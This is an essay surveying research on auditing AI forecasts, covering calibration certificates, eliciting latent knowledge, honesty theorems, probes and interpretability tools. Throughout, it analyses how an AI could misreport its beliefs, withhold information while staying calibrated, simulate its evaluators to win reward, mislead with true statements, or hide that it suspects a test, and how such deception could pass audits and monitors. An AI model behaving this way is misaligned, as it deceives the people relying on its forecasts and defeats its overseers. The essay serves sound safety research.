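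Wang's lower bound of 1/2 on the worst-case error is too high, because it requires a world where every frequency exceeds the forecast by 1, which is possible only if all the forecasts are 0. A corrected version compares three worlds: one where the forecasts are calibrated, one where every event happens, and one where no event happens. The ECE is 0 in the first and at least 1/2 in one of the other two, so the worst-case error is at least 1/4, which is still far too large for an audit.

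Wang applies the theorem to the common practice of having one language model judge another. The application is correct about what can be guaranteed, but a judge that knows the right answers in effect supplies its own outcomes. The auditor then needs real outcomes to establish how reliable the judge is.

### A minimum of miscalibration

The two-world argument works only if both worlds are possible. When questions are logically related, there may be no world in which all the answers are calibrated. Suppose a system gives patients, on average, an 80% chance of living and also an 80% chance of dying. These probabilities add up to 160%, but the actual frequencies must add up to 100%, so the errors for the two questions total at least 60 points. The average ECE of the two questions is therefore at least 0.3, which an auditor can calculate before any outcomes are known.

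*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) works out the largest minimum calibration error that can be proved from a system's answers alone. Its main example, put in terms of 400 patients, shows why this minimum can be smaller than the visible contradictions in those answers suggest.

| Patients | Chance of living | Chance of dying | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
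| 100 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The answers contradict each other for every patient, but each column averages 0.5, so the averages don't show the contradiction. The first two rows don't prove miscalibration either. If everyone in the first row dies and everyone in the second lives, the forecasts of 0 and 1 are right, and half of the 200 patients given a 0.5 chance of dying die.

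The third row is different because no other patients have a 0.75 chance of dying. If a fraction s of this row lives, the forecast of 0 is too low by s, and the forecast of 0.75 is off by the difference between s and 0.25. These two errors add up to at least 0.25 whatever s is. Patients in the first row cannot offset the error in the forecast of 0, because a frequency cannot be negative. The same reasoning applies to the fourth row. Together the two rows contain half the patients, so the ECEs of the two questions add up to at least 1/8 and average at least 1/16.

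An auditor could get a higher figure by grouping patients who received the same pair of answers. In each group, the errors in the two answers must add up to at least the difference between the answers' sum and 1. Averaged over the patients and the two questions, this minimum is 3/16. But it applies to a stricter kind of calibration, which requires each forecast to be right given both answers. An auditor who reported it as ordinary calibration error would be claiming three times as much error as can be proved from the answers.

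To find such a minimum for a real system, Kato uses a bettor who never learns the outcomes. The bettor's stake on each question may depend only on the system's answer to it, and the profit on each case is what the bettor would make under the least favourable outcome. In expectation, this profit cannot exceed the average ECE, so if the average profit over many cases is still positive after subtracting a margin for chance, it proves a minimum of miscalibration. Kato calls the result a *certificate*. The stakes may change only gradually with the answer, because otherwise a tiny change in the forecasts could make the minimum jump from 0 to more than 1/4. ECE can also jump after a tiny change in the forecasts, and the smooth calibration error prevents this with the same restriction.

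Kato tested four systems on sorting news stories into four topics (AG News) and encyclopedia entries into 14 categories (DBpedia-14). Each system gave separate probabilities for related statements, such as "this story is about sport" and "this story is not about sport". Kato fixed the method and registered it publicly before collecting the main data.

| System | AG News | DBpedia-14 |
|---|---|---|
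| Jev, a commercial decision model | 0.029 | not tested |
| Eikos-4B, an open decision model | 0.095 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, the language model beneath Eikos | 0.185 | 0.194 |
| A DeBERTa text classifier | 0.070 | 0.032 |

All seven certificates are positive, and the auditor can be 95% confident that none of them overstates the average ECE. Jev did not meet the registered condition for a full test on DBpedia-14. The certificates became positive after 170 to 1,580 items. They were about half to nine tenths of the actual errors, which Kato estimated using the true categories. Simply checking whether the average answers added up did about as well as the more flexible bets, so an auditor could start with that check.

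This is good evidence that the method works on real systems, but it comes from cases where the true categories already existed. Nobody has yet shown that the method finds as much in forecasts of distant events. The method also depends on the auditor correctly describing how the possible outcomes are logically related. An auditor who forgot that a football match can end in a draw would wrongly reject a forecaster who gives the home team a 40% chance of winning and the away team 30%.

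A certificate proves only that at least one question has an ECE as large as the stated minimum, without identifying which one. If the chances of living and dying add up to 160%, for example, the forecasts of living could be perfectly calibrated and all the error could be in the forecasts of dying.

A developer can also remove the contradiction behind a certificate without making the probabilities accurate. Moving each set of answers to the nearest coherent set never worsens its total Brier score, but Kato gives an example in which this adjustment increases the calibration error. The adjusted answers no longer contradict one another, so the auditor can detect the remaining error only by comparing them with outcomes.

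## Whether a stated probability is what the system believes, 2021 to 2026

Comparing a system's answers with outcomes, or with each other, tests only what the system states. Since 2021, AI safety researchers have asked how a developer could train a system to report the probabilities it actually holds, and whether anyone could confirm that the training worked.

### Honesty and accuracy

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) separate honesty from accuracy in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* with the example of a football referee. He cannot see whether a player is offside, so he relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they make a mistake, he repeats it, and his call is honest but false. Another referee has perfect linesmen but thinks they have been bribed, so he overrules a correct call. He is also honest, but his false call comes from a wrong model of the world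 rather than a lack of information.

Under one definition, an answer is honest if no other answer is more probable under the speaker's own model, given what the speaker has observed. This definition covers plain assertions, so a system that gives a patient a 51% chance of living and one that gives her a 99% chance are both honest if they say "she will live". The standard for an honest probability is stricter, because the system must state the probability it actually holds.

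Asking whether a stated probability is what the system believes assumes that the system holds a particular probability. Friedl and colleagues represent a system's beliefs as a causal model, without choosing between philosophical theories that identify beliefs with internal representations and those that identify them with patterns of behaviour. A language model whose forecast changes when someone rewords the question may not hold any single probability, and it is then unclear what an honest answer would be.

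If a system does hold definite probabilities, honesty and calibration can occur in any combination. In the hospital file, where 700 of 1,000 patients lived, four programs might look like this:

| | Calibrated | Miscalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Knows only the survival rate and gives everyone 0.7 | Learned from a hospital where 90% lived and gives everyone 0.9 |
| Dishonest | Knows who will live and gives everyone 0.7 | Knows who will live and gives everyone 0.95 |

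An auditor who has the outcomes can tell which column a program belongs in, but also needs to know what the program believes to tell which row it belongs in.

### Knowing the outcome and saying 0.7

The calibrated but dishonest program has the same information as predictor B but states predictor A's probabilities. Its file is identical to A's, so no test of the file can distinguish the two. Letting the auditor query the program freely does not help if it also answers 0.7 to those queries. If a rival states B's probabilities in advance, the auditor learns that the outcomes were predictable, but not that this program could have predicted them.

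A program can also withhold only part of its information. Suppose it has the correct probability q of survival for each patient, given all its information. It uses that information to sort patients into groups and gives everyone in a group the group's average q. Apart from chance, the share of each group that survives will equal the stated probability, so the forecasts are calibrated however the program forms the groups.

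With perfect knowledge, the program could imitate predictor C by assigning a survival probability of 0.9 to 450 patients who will live and 50 who will die. It would thereby determine which 50 patients are falsely reassured. An auditor could discover this by checking calibration in a group that contains many of the 50, but would first have to think of checking that group.

The Brier score penalises withholding. If an auditor knows that the developers trained the program only to minimise this score, and that the training worked well, the auditor can consider withholding on such a scale unlikely. But the file does not contain these facts about the training.

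### Misreporting one question in 10,000

A system might instead be accurate and honest on almost everything, and misreport only on one kind of question that makes up one in 10,000. If an auditor checks the outcomes of 10,000 questions drawn at random, the chance of missing that kind altogether is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37.

The auditor needs about 30,000 questions for a 95% chance of including at least one.

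One outcome is rarely enough to refute a stated probability. Suppose the system states 0.1 but believes 0.5, and 0.5 is correct. Half the time the event does not happen, and the forecast looks good. When it does happen, the forecast had still given it a one-in-ten chance. If the system also stated 0.1 on 1,000 other questions, about 100 of those events will happen, give or take nine or ten, so one more will not stand out. Even an auditor who knows which kind of question to suspect typically needs about six of them before the outcomes are 20 times as likely under 0.5 as under 0.1. If one question in 10,000 is of that kind, a random sample would need about 60,000 questions to include six.

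An auditor who suspects a particular subject should therefore ask about it directly, because six well-chosen questions can be as informative as 60,000 random ones. This works only if their outcomes can be trusted. If a system misreports only when someone has secretly tampered with the instruments that record outcomes, its false answers will match the record.

### Two reporters that agree wherever anyone can check

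Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, study this problem with an imaginary diamond vault whose defences are operated by an AI system. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any series of actions, and the system carries out the series whose predicted video people like best. People like videos that show the diamond on its pedestal, but the actions are too complicated for them to follow. The system may therefore choose actions that replace the diamond with a fake or feed the camera a false picture.

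A predictor that forecasts such a video correctly must contain, in some form, the information that the camera will stop showing the real room. Christiano and colleagues call the task of extracting this information *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

An obvious method is to add a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Developers train the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer and hope it will also answer correctly where they are not. This training might produce a *direct translator*, which puts the predictor's model of the world into human terms, or a *human simulator*, which gives the answer a person watching the video would give.

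| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes it and feeds the camera a false picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

The reporters give different answers only when the camera shows a false picture, and people cannot label those cases correctly. Their answers on the training cases are identical, so they have the same loss, and the labels do not determine which one training finds. If people mislabel some cases, training favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces their mistakes.

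An auditor who takes the outcomes from the video has the same problem. The auditor records that the diamond is there, so the human simulator is perfectly calibrated against the record, while the direct translator appears to make errors.

Christiano and colleagues say that a model knew better only if it understands the question, its answer is plainly wrong, and it knows that the answer is wrong. They think the last condition is most likely to hold when a model correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event happened. A similar case would be a hospital program that gave every patient a 0.7 chance of living but correctly predicted which patients would come to a check-up five years later.

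Better training data helps only partly. A person could operate the vault, secretly tamper with the camera and then label the video truthfully. Such examples would rule out a reporter that gives the answer an ordinary viewer would give. But a more capable reporter could account for every trick that people know about and answer all these cases correctly. It would fail only when the AI used a trick that no person understands, such as an unknown way to corrupt a computer's memory. AI assistants could teach people more tricks, but Christiano and colleagues argue that training a network to exploit a fact may be much easier than training one to explain it.

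*ARC's first technical report*, in which the Alignment Research Center announced this work, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The centre then held a contest for solutions in early 2022. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, but found a counterexample to each of the main approaches.

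One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, because the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. But a reporter could earn the reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video. Another proposal was to penalise abrupt changes in a reporter's answers. In its example, a robber puts a screen in front of the camera faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames. The translator's answers barely change from one attempt to the next, while the simulator's answer suddenly switches from no to yes. The penalty would therefore favour the translator, unless the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" changes a sentence only slightly but reverses its meaning, so the translator's answers would then change abruptly too.

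These counterexamples do not show how often the proposals would fail in practice. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if it fails in any coherent case they can imagine, however unlikely, because they want one that will still work for much more capable systems. They find it plausible that simple training on easy questions would sometimes produce the translator.

### An impossibility theorem

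Friedl and colleagues turned the problem into mathematics. They describe the world as a graph of variables with arrows from causes to effects, including the agent's answer and its reward. The reward can depend only on variables that the developers observe, and so not on the agent's beliefs. An evaluator forms a best guess about the right answer and gives a reward of 1 if the agent's answer matches it and 0 otherwise. An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of situations if it earns the highest possible expected reward in each of them. Their main theorem says:

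Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations but would make some elsewhere. If the training method selects only for robust capability in training, it may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one.

The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable answer with the goal of giving the answer the evaluator will accept. In training these answers are always the same, so the same behaviour is best for both goals. An agent that has an accurate model of the world and always pursues the evaluator's approval therefore earns full reward throughout training, and an indifferent method may produce it. When the evaluator is wrong, this agent gives the evaluator's answer even though its own model gives a higher probability to a different one.

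Under a related theorem, every robustly capable agent is dishonest if evaluators make predictable mistakes during training. Suppose evaluators are wrong on 10% of the training questions, always because they trust a sharp picture. An agent that knows and reports the truth earns 90% of the possible reward, while one that has learned their habit earns all of it. If the same number of mistakes were random, no agent could do better than to give the most probable answer, so the incentive would favour honesty. The theorem applies only to agents that earn the highest possible reward, which real systems rarely do, so a real system that had not learned the evaluators' habit could still be honest. The theorem also assumes that the agent's answer affects only its reward, which excludes forecasts that people act on.

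The main theorem is correct but weaker than the paper's title suggests. It assumes that a training method may produce any fully rewarded agent, so the proof only has to find a dishonest one among them. Formally, a method is indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it could produce either. This definition includes no probabilities, so the theorem rules out certainty that an agent will be honest but is compatible with honest agents emerging nearly every time. Real training methods are more likely to produce some solutions than others, and they often favor simpler ones. But nobody has shown that the honest solution is usually simpler, and in many of the Alignment Research Center's counterexamples the human simulator is simpler.

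The theorem does not rule out methods that treat two agents differently even when they behave identically in training. Friedl and colleagues mention feedback based on a model's internal workings as a subject for future research. Developers could also extend training to situations where evaluators used to make mistakes, if they find a way to get the right answers there. The theorem would still apply if evaluators would be wrong in some other situation.

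Some of the assumptions make the problem easier than it really is. For example, Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers share the same list of variables, which avoids the problem of translating between different ways of describing the world.

The theorem is about assertions, but proper scoring rules have the same problem with probabilities. Suppose a system gives the diamond a 0.05 chance of being in the vault and a 0.99 chance of appearing in the record. If an auditor computes the Brier score from the record, saying 0.99 has an expected score of about 0.01, which is better than the score of about 0.89 expected for the honest answer of 0.05. Friedl and colleagues also note that a scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to be honest on the questions that somebody scores, whereas the goal of ELK is a system that stays honest even when it gets no reward for it.

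More encouragingly, they also prove that if an agent's observations settle the answer to a question, then above some level of capability its honest answers are exactly the true ones. This is because a more capable agent must have a more accurate model of the world, which eventually gives the true answer a probability above one half. The result does not cover a patient who really has a 70% chance of living, because nothing the agent observes settles whether she will live.

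### Training toward a posterior

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose Scientist AI, a predictor that does not rely on an evaluator's approval. It estimates how probable a statement is, given a fixed body of data. They call a predictor honest if it is "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic", meaning that its answers depend on the data and its starting assumptions, and not on the effects the answers will have.

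The target of the training is a Bayesian posterior. It starts with a *prior*, which gives each possible explanation of the world an initial probability, with higher probabilities for simpler ones. It then raises the probability of the explanations that fit the data well and lowers the rest. If P₀ is the prior and D the data, the target for a statement y in context x is

P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D).

Before training, a program labels every item of data. It records measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts, and nearly everything else as something a named source said at a certain time. If a website says that a drug works, the predictor therefore learns only that the website said so. When the predictor explains why somebody made a claim, it must include the claim's truth among the possible causes and give it a probability.

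Suppose the prior gives a drug a 50% chance of working. Several websites that copy from one another recommend it, which has a probability of 0.9 if it works and 0.8 if it doesn't. A trial finds no benefit, which has a probability of 0.05 if it works and 0.95 if it doesn't. The posterior probability that the drug works is then

(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.06.

A model that imitated the websites would recommend the drug. Scientist AI should instead give a high probability to "this website will recommend the drug" and about 0.06 to "the drug works". The labels also separate the human simulator's answer from the direct translator's in the vault example. "A person who watched the video said that the diamond is there" may be very probable even if "the diamond is there" is not.

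In this design, training must also never reward the predictor for the effects of its forecasts. Bengio and colleagues argue that training then gives the predictor no incentive to steer events. Before releasing an answer, separate software uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would increase the chance of a named harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

### What Bengio and colleagues prove

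The paper contains several proofs, but it assumes the convergence that matters most.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Only the posterior minimises the training objective | Design requirement |
| On the questions people ask it, the predictor converges to the posterior as training continues | Assumption |
| If it converges, confident errors become vanishingly rare | Proved |
| On statements that the data settle, its verdicts approach those of a posterior with unlimited data | Proved, given informative data and enough computation |
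| It understands statements as people intend them | Assumption, with supporting arguments |
| It is accurate overall | Argued from the claims above |
| The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two factors | Proved, if training can enrich dangerous predictors only by a limited factor |
| That product is small | Argued |

An error is confident if, for example, the predictor gives a probability above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9. The two numbers then differ by more than 0.05, so if the share of questions with such a difference shrinks to zero, the share with confident errors must too.

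A program can satisfy this condition without reporting all the information it has. The program that can identify who will live but outputs 0.7 for everyone never makes a confident error, because it never gives a confident forecast. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor's hidden layers might contain information its answers don't reveal, without violating the condition. Full convergence would rule out such omissions where the data imply better forecasts, but Bengio and colleagues assume convergence.

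The safety bound limits the chance that training produces a predictor that would cause a specified harm even with the release check in place. It is the product of two factors. The first is the largest share of such predictors, before training, among those with similar loss. The second is the most that training could multiply that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could multiply it by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Nobody can compute either factor in practice.

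To suggest how small the share might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that could do severe harm only if the predictor wrongly approved 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They say this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. But the 10^−20,000 figure depends on it, and a single mistaken rule inside the network, such as "replies in a kind tone are safe", could produce all 10,000 errors at once.

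### How each side can answer the other

Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI. Its defenders can reply that the theorem requires a training method that favours neither the honest agent nor the simulator, and that training towards the posterior does not meet this condition. The posterior gives "the diamond is there" a definite probability even when nobody can check it, so an objective that only the posterior minimises distinguishes the honest agent from the simulator. The evaluator's verdict becomes one more piece of data to explain, and a theory in which robbers sometimes deceive cameras may explain all the data better than one in which cameras are always right.

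This is a good answer to the theorem as stated, but it depends on having such an objective. Nobody can compute the posterior for a realistic world, and Bengio and colleagues list what the objective must achieve without giving a complete algorithm. A workable objective would have to rely on recorded data and consistency between answers. A network might then learn to take "the diamond is there" to mean "a careful observer would report that the diamond is there", and fit nearly all the data as well as a network that takes the sentence literally.

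Bengio and colleagues expect a network that gives a statement such a distorted meaning to do worse, because the same statement also has to fit measurements, translations, contradictions and reports from many other sources. That seems reasonable for most everyday facts, but it is least convincing when every available observer and instrument would be fooled, which is the case ELK is about. Bengio and colleagues accept that their design only partly solves ELK, since a network may have beliefs it cannot put into words.

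They also argue that safety does not require a full solution, because to do serious harm, a hidden aim inside the network would have to distort many safety-related answers in a coordinated way, which would raise the loss. But they limit the argument to harms that require many errors or very large ones. It gives little protection against a system that misreports one question in 10,000 if a modest error there is enough to cause harm.

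### Whether outcomes could confirm the conditions

An auditor cannot confirm from outcomes that a predictor is close to the posterior. Outcomes come from the world, not the posterior, which may itself be miscalibrated if the prior is poor or there is little data. Good calibration also doesn't imply that a predictor is close to the posterior, since predictor A would be perfectly calibrated even if the data supported C's numbers.

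Showing that a predictor is far from the posterior is easier than showing that it is close. The posterior is coherent, so large contradictions between a predictor's answers prove that it has not converged. The auditor can also test statements whose truth is determined by the data, such as the results of computations. If a rival trained on the same data assigns the outcomes a vastly higher probability, either the predictor is far from the posterior or the prior was poor. But a random sample will often miss rare failures, and the convergence assumption allows some rare failures at every finite stage of training.

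Bengio and colleagues say it is hard to certify from a system's behaviour alone that it has no preferences about consequences. An auditor with access to the training code can at least check whether it explicitly rewards or selects models according to what happened after their forecasts. For the safety bound, they suggest training many predictors independently and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

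They also suggest asking the predictor about a claim in two ways, once as a fact and once as something a source might say. If it gave both versions the same probability even for sources known to be unreliable, it would probably have learned to imitate its sources. Different probabilities would be more encouraging, although a network that simulates one very careful observer could also give them.

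## Evidence of belief beyond outcomes, 2023 to 2026

A system that can predict who will live but states 0.7 for everyone produces the same record of probabilities and outcomes as one that has only the survival rate, so an auditor needs other evidence to determine what a system believes. Since 2023, researchers have studied systems' decisions, their internal activity, the probabilities they assign to words, their answers under pressure, and how well their answers predict those of other systems. Any of these can expose a false report that outcomes would miss, but only if the auditor makes an assumption about how a system's beliefs affect that evidence.

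### What a choice reveals

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) test whether a language model's decisions are consistent with the probabilities it states. They ask the model how likely a patient is to have a disease and, in a separate session, what it would do about the same patient. If the stated probability is the belief that guides the choice, then among patients given the same probability, the choice should not help predict who has the disease.

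To see why, write x for the patient's description, b for the system's belief and a for its action. The system sees x but not the outcome, so any randomness in its choice is unrelated to the outcome once x is known. If the choice also depends on x only through b, then everyone with the same b has the same chance of receiving action a, whether or not she has the disease:

P(a | b, disease) = P(a | b, no disease).

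By Bayes' theorem, learning a then leaves the probability of disease unchanged:

P(disease | b, a) = P(disease | b).

A system that wrongly believes a probability is 0.9 still passes the test if it states 0.9 and acts on it, so the test separates honesty from calibration. The test assumes that the system cares only about its action and the outcome, and not about other details of the description. Otherwise any behaviour would fit any belief, since the system might treat patients over 60 because it prefers to, whatever it believes about the outcome.

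Suppose a program has the same information as predictor C, so it believes 0.9 for half of the 1,000 patients and 0.5 for the rest, but it states 0.7 for all of them. In a separate session, the auditor asks it which patients to invite to a study that needs people who will be alive in five years.

| Stated probability | Choice | Patients | Lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Invite | 500 | 450 |
| 0.7 | Don't invite | 500 | 250 |

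If 0.7 were the belief behind these choices, about 70% of each group would have lived. An auditor who uses the choices as well as the stated probability can predict survival with C's Brier score of 0.17, which is 19% lower than A's 0.21. A program that knew only the survival rate would have had to choose at random, so its choices would not have helped the auditor.

A system can also pass by stating random numbers and acting at random. Yamin and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that choices must shift consistently as the stated probability rises. With two possible actions, one must never become less common. They prove that a system meeting both conditions behaves exactly like some near-rational agent (one that tends to choose the action it expects to be better, but not every time) that believes the stated probabilities. The auditor then cannot reject the stated beliefs without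 knowing more about the system's preferences.

These tests can miss a lot of misreporting. A program that believes the probabilities for two groups are 0.5 and 0.9 but states 0.8 and 0.95 would pass, because its statements still separate the groups and its choices still follow its statements. Similarly, someone who carries an umbrella only when her stated chance of rain reaches 0.3 may be exaggerating the chance, or may just dislike carrying umbrellas. To work out what she actually believes, an auditor has to know how much she minds getting wet and carrying an umbrella. A program that hides what it knows in both its statements and its choices also passes, and Yamin and colleagues say that their tests would not rule out a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver.

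### Diagnoses by four models

Yamin and colleagues applied the test to four medical tasks. Two used real records of heart disease and diabetes, and two used simulated cases of children with fever or persistent crying, based on networks of probabilities that a paediatric expert built. For each task, they took 200 cases and repeated the questions five times. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

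| Model | Average reduction in error from knowing the choice | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |

All 16 combinations of model and task failed a statistical test of independence. The failures look milder when measured by the reduction in error, which was clearly above zero in only eight combinations. The reduction averaged 16% for heart disease and 2% for fever. Choices clearly moved with the stated probabilities in nine combinations, and clearly violated the second condition in only one, Llama on fever.

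The models could have failed these tests without concealing anything. If a model distinguishes 0.68 from 0.72 internally but prints 0.7 for both, its choices can reveal a difference that rounding hid. Random variation between sessions has a similar effect. The results do show that the printed number often omits information that the model uses, especially in Llama's case. The test also needs the true diagnoses, so, like calibration, it cannot check a forecast about 2040 until the outcome is known.

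### Probes with better calibration

Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem does not rule out methods that examine a network's internal activity. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tested one such method, using probes on three language models that answered questions about future events. Each probe uses a model's internal activity to estimate the probability that the model's answer is correct. The researchers trained the probes on past answers they knew to be right or wrong, and did not change the models.

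The table compares the probes with the models' stated confidence. "Ranking" is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | ECE, probe | ECE, stated | Ranking, probe | Ranking, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
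| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

The probes had a much lower calibration error in every case. But for the first model, which its developers had trained specially for forecasting, the probe was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Answers to which this model gave a probability of 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those it gave 0.75 were right 44% of the time. An auditor could correct much of this miscalibration without looking inside the network, by replacing 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44. The probe's lower error is therefore poor evidence that the network held information missing from the model's stated probabilities.

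The GLM models provide better evidence because their probes also ranked the answers better. Some of that advantage could come from written reasoning that had already revealed the answer or a probability. With such cases removed, the advantage remained clear for GLM-4.5-Air but not for GLM-4.7-Flash. Another test used competition mathematics and a model trained to state its confidence well. The probe again ranked answers better, but the stated confidence, once rescaled, had a slightly lower calibration error (0.125 compared with 0.143).

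The researchers also removed news articles from the forecasting model's prompt, one at a time. In 460 cases this moved the stated probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those, the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance, so an auditor who read only the reasoning would have missed the article's influence. The probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those 107 cases. A larger model from the same developer stated almost the same confidence whether or not it was allowed to reason first, which is another reason to doubt that written reasoning explains where a probability came from.

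### Whose probability a probe reports

A probe that predicts outcomes well may not measure the system's own probability. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare it to someone who forecasts share prices using advice from an uncle who is always wrong. When the uncle expects a rise, the forecaster predicts a fall. The forecasts are very accurate and depend entirely on the advice, but they are the opposite of what the uncle believes.

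The same could happen in a hospital. Suppose a network has learned to treat a certain mark on a scan as a bad sign, though patients who have it usually survive. Internally, the network assigns such a patient a 0.1 chance of survival. A probe trained on outcomes would learn to associate the network's activity for this mark with survival, and might report 0.9. The probe would be well calibrated, but an auditor who took its output for the system's belief would wrongly conclude that the system was lying when it reported 0.1, the probability it actually believed.

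Levinstein and Herrmann argue that internal activity represents a belief only if it carries information about whether something is true, the system uses it in its task, and it can be wrong. They take these conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Training on outcomes is designed to meet only the first condition. The scan example fails the second because the system acts on 0.1, not 0.9.

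Their experiments showed that a probe can easily track something other than truth. They trained probes on true and false statements that they fed to Meta's LLaMA 30B. The probes classified new scientific statements correctly 81% to 83% of the time, but when the statements contained a "not", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Training on negated statements about companies as well as the original scientific statements raised that accuracy only to between 53% and 60%. A probe might also learn to detect whether a statement is both true and commonly believed, which would match the labels on almost every statement that people can label with confidence.

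Training without labels does not avoid this problem. One method looks for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes often learned just to detect the word "not", and were right only 50% to 57% of the time. The probabilities of "true and commonly believed" and its negation also add up to 1, so coherence cannot single out truth, just as the absence of a Dutch book cannot. The method also cannot find a system's exact probability. To stop the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, its training penalises the square of the smaller probability, which favours extreme answers whatever the system believes. Answers of 0.6 and 0.4 receive a penalty of 0.16, while answers of 0.99 and 0.01 receive only 0.0001.

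Later work has made the condition about use easier to test. An auditor could apply Yamin and colleagues' comparison with decisions to a probe's output as well as to a stated number. But this would not identify the uncle, because someone who buys shares when the forecaster expects them to fall looks exactly like someone who wants to lose money, unless the auditor knows what he wants. Removing articles provides a different kind of evidence. The probe's output and the model's forecast both responded to the removals, which makes it less likely that the probe found something irrelevant to the forecast. The forecast still may not depend on the activity the probe reads, because the missing article could have affected both separately. To find out, an auditor would have to alter that activity directly and see whether the forecast changed.

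Even a probe that detected every false statement would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably mislead without saying anything false. For example, a program that internally predicts a patient's death could mislead her with the true statement that most people with her diagnosis live.

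None of this implies that language models have no beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann reject the argument that a system trained to predict words cannot have beliefs, because keeping track of what is true may help it make those predictions. They consider the question largely empirical.

### Turning activity into sentences

A probe can detect only what its trainers chose to look for. At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed a more open-ended tool, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two copies of the language model under study. One copy turns some of the model's internal activity into a written description, and the other reconstructs the activity from that description. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate.

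This training needs no labels or outcomes, so the descriptions cannot simply repeat what an evaluator wanted to hear. But it doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being true. The two copies could settle on wording that works as a private code, or that mixes accurate details with invented ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings by independent methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. An outcome record would never reveal that kind of belief, though a sentence such as "this seems to be a test" does not give a numerical probability.

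Anthropic has since given such tools more weight. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says its researchers now focus on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so auditors may learn less from what a model writes. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn internal activity into text, but Lindsey says these are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An auditor should treat their descriptions as leads to investigate.

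### The chance of a word

Language models also produce probabilities as part of their normal operation. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every *token* (a word or part of one) that could come next. If a model is asked whether a patient will live, the probability of "yes" is the probability that "yes" comes next in the text, which may not match how likely the model believes the patient is to live.

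Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, explain why this is a mistake with the example of a biased coin. Suppose it has a 60% chance of landing heads. Three different numbers could then be the right probability for the word "heads":

- A model that imitates text should match how often people write "heads" in such a sentence. This might be 80% if writers mention heads more often than tails.
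- A model that tries to answer correctly should always say "heads", with a probability of 100%. It will then be right 60% of the time. If it said "heads" only 60% of the time, it would be right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases.
- Only a model whose task is to reproduce the coin's behaviour should give "heads" a probability of 60%.

Modern language models go through several stages of training with different goals. The first stage teaches a model to imitate text. Later stages reward good answers, which shifts probability towards the single best answer, while a penalty usually keeps the model from moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The probability a model assigns to an answer therefore has no fixed meaning as the chance of an event. Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state a probability explicitly, so that the number at least refers to the event. The auditor must still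 determine whether the model is reporting that number honestly.

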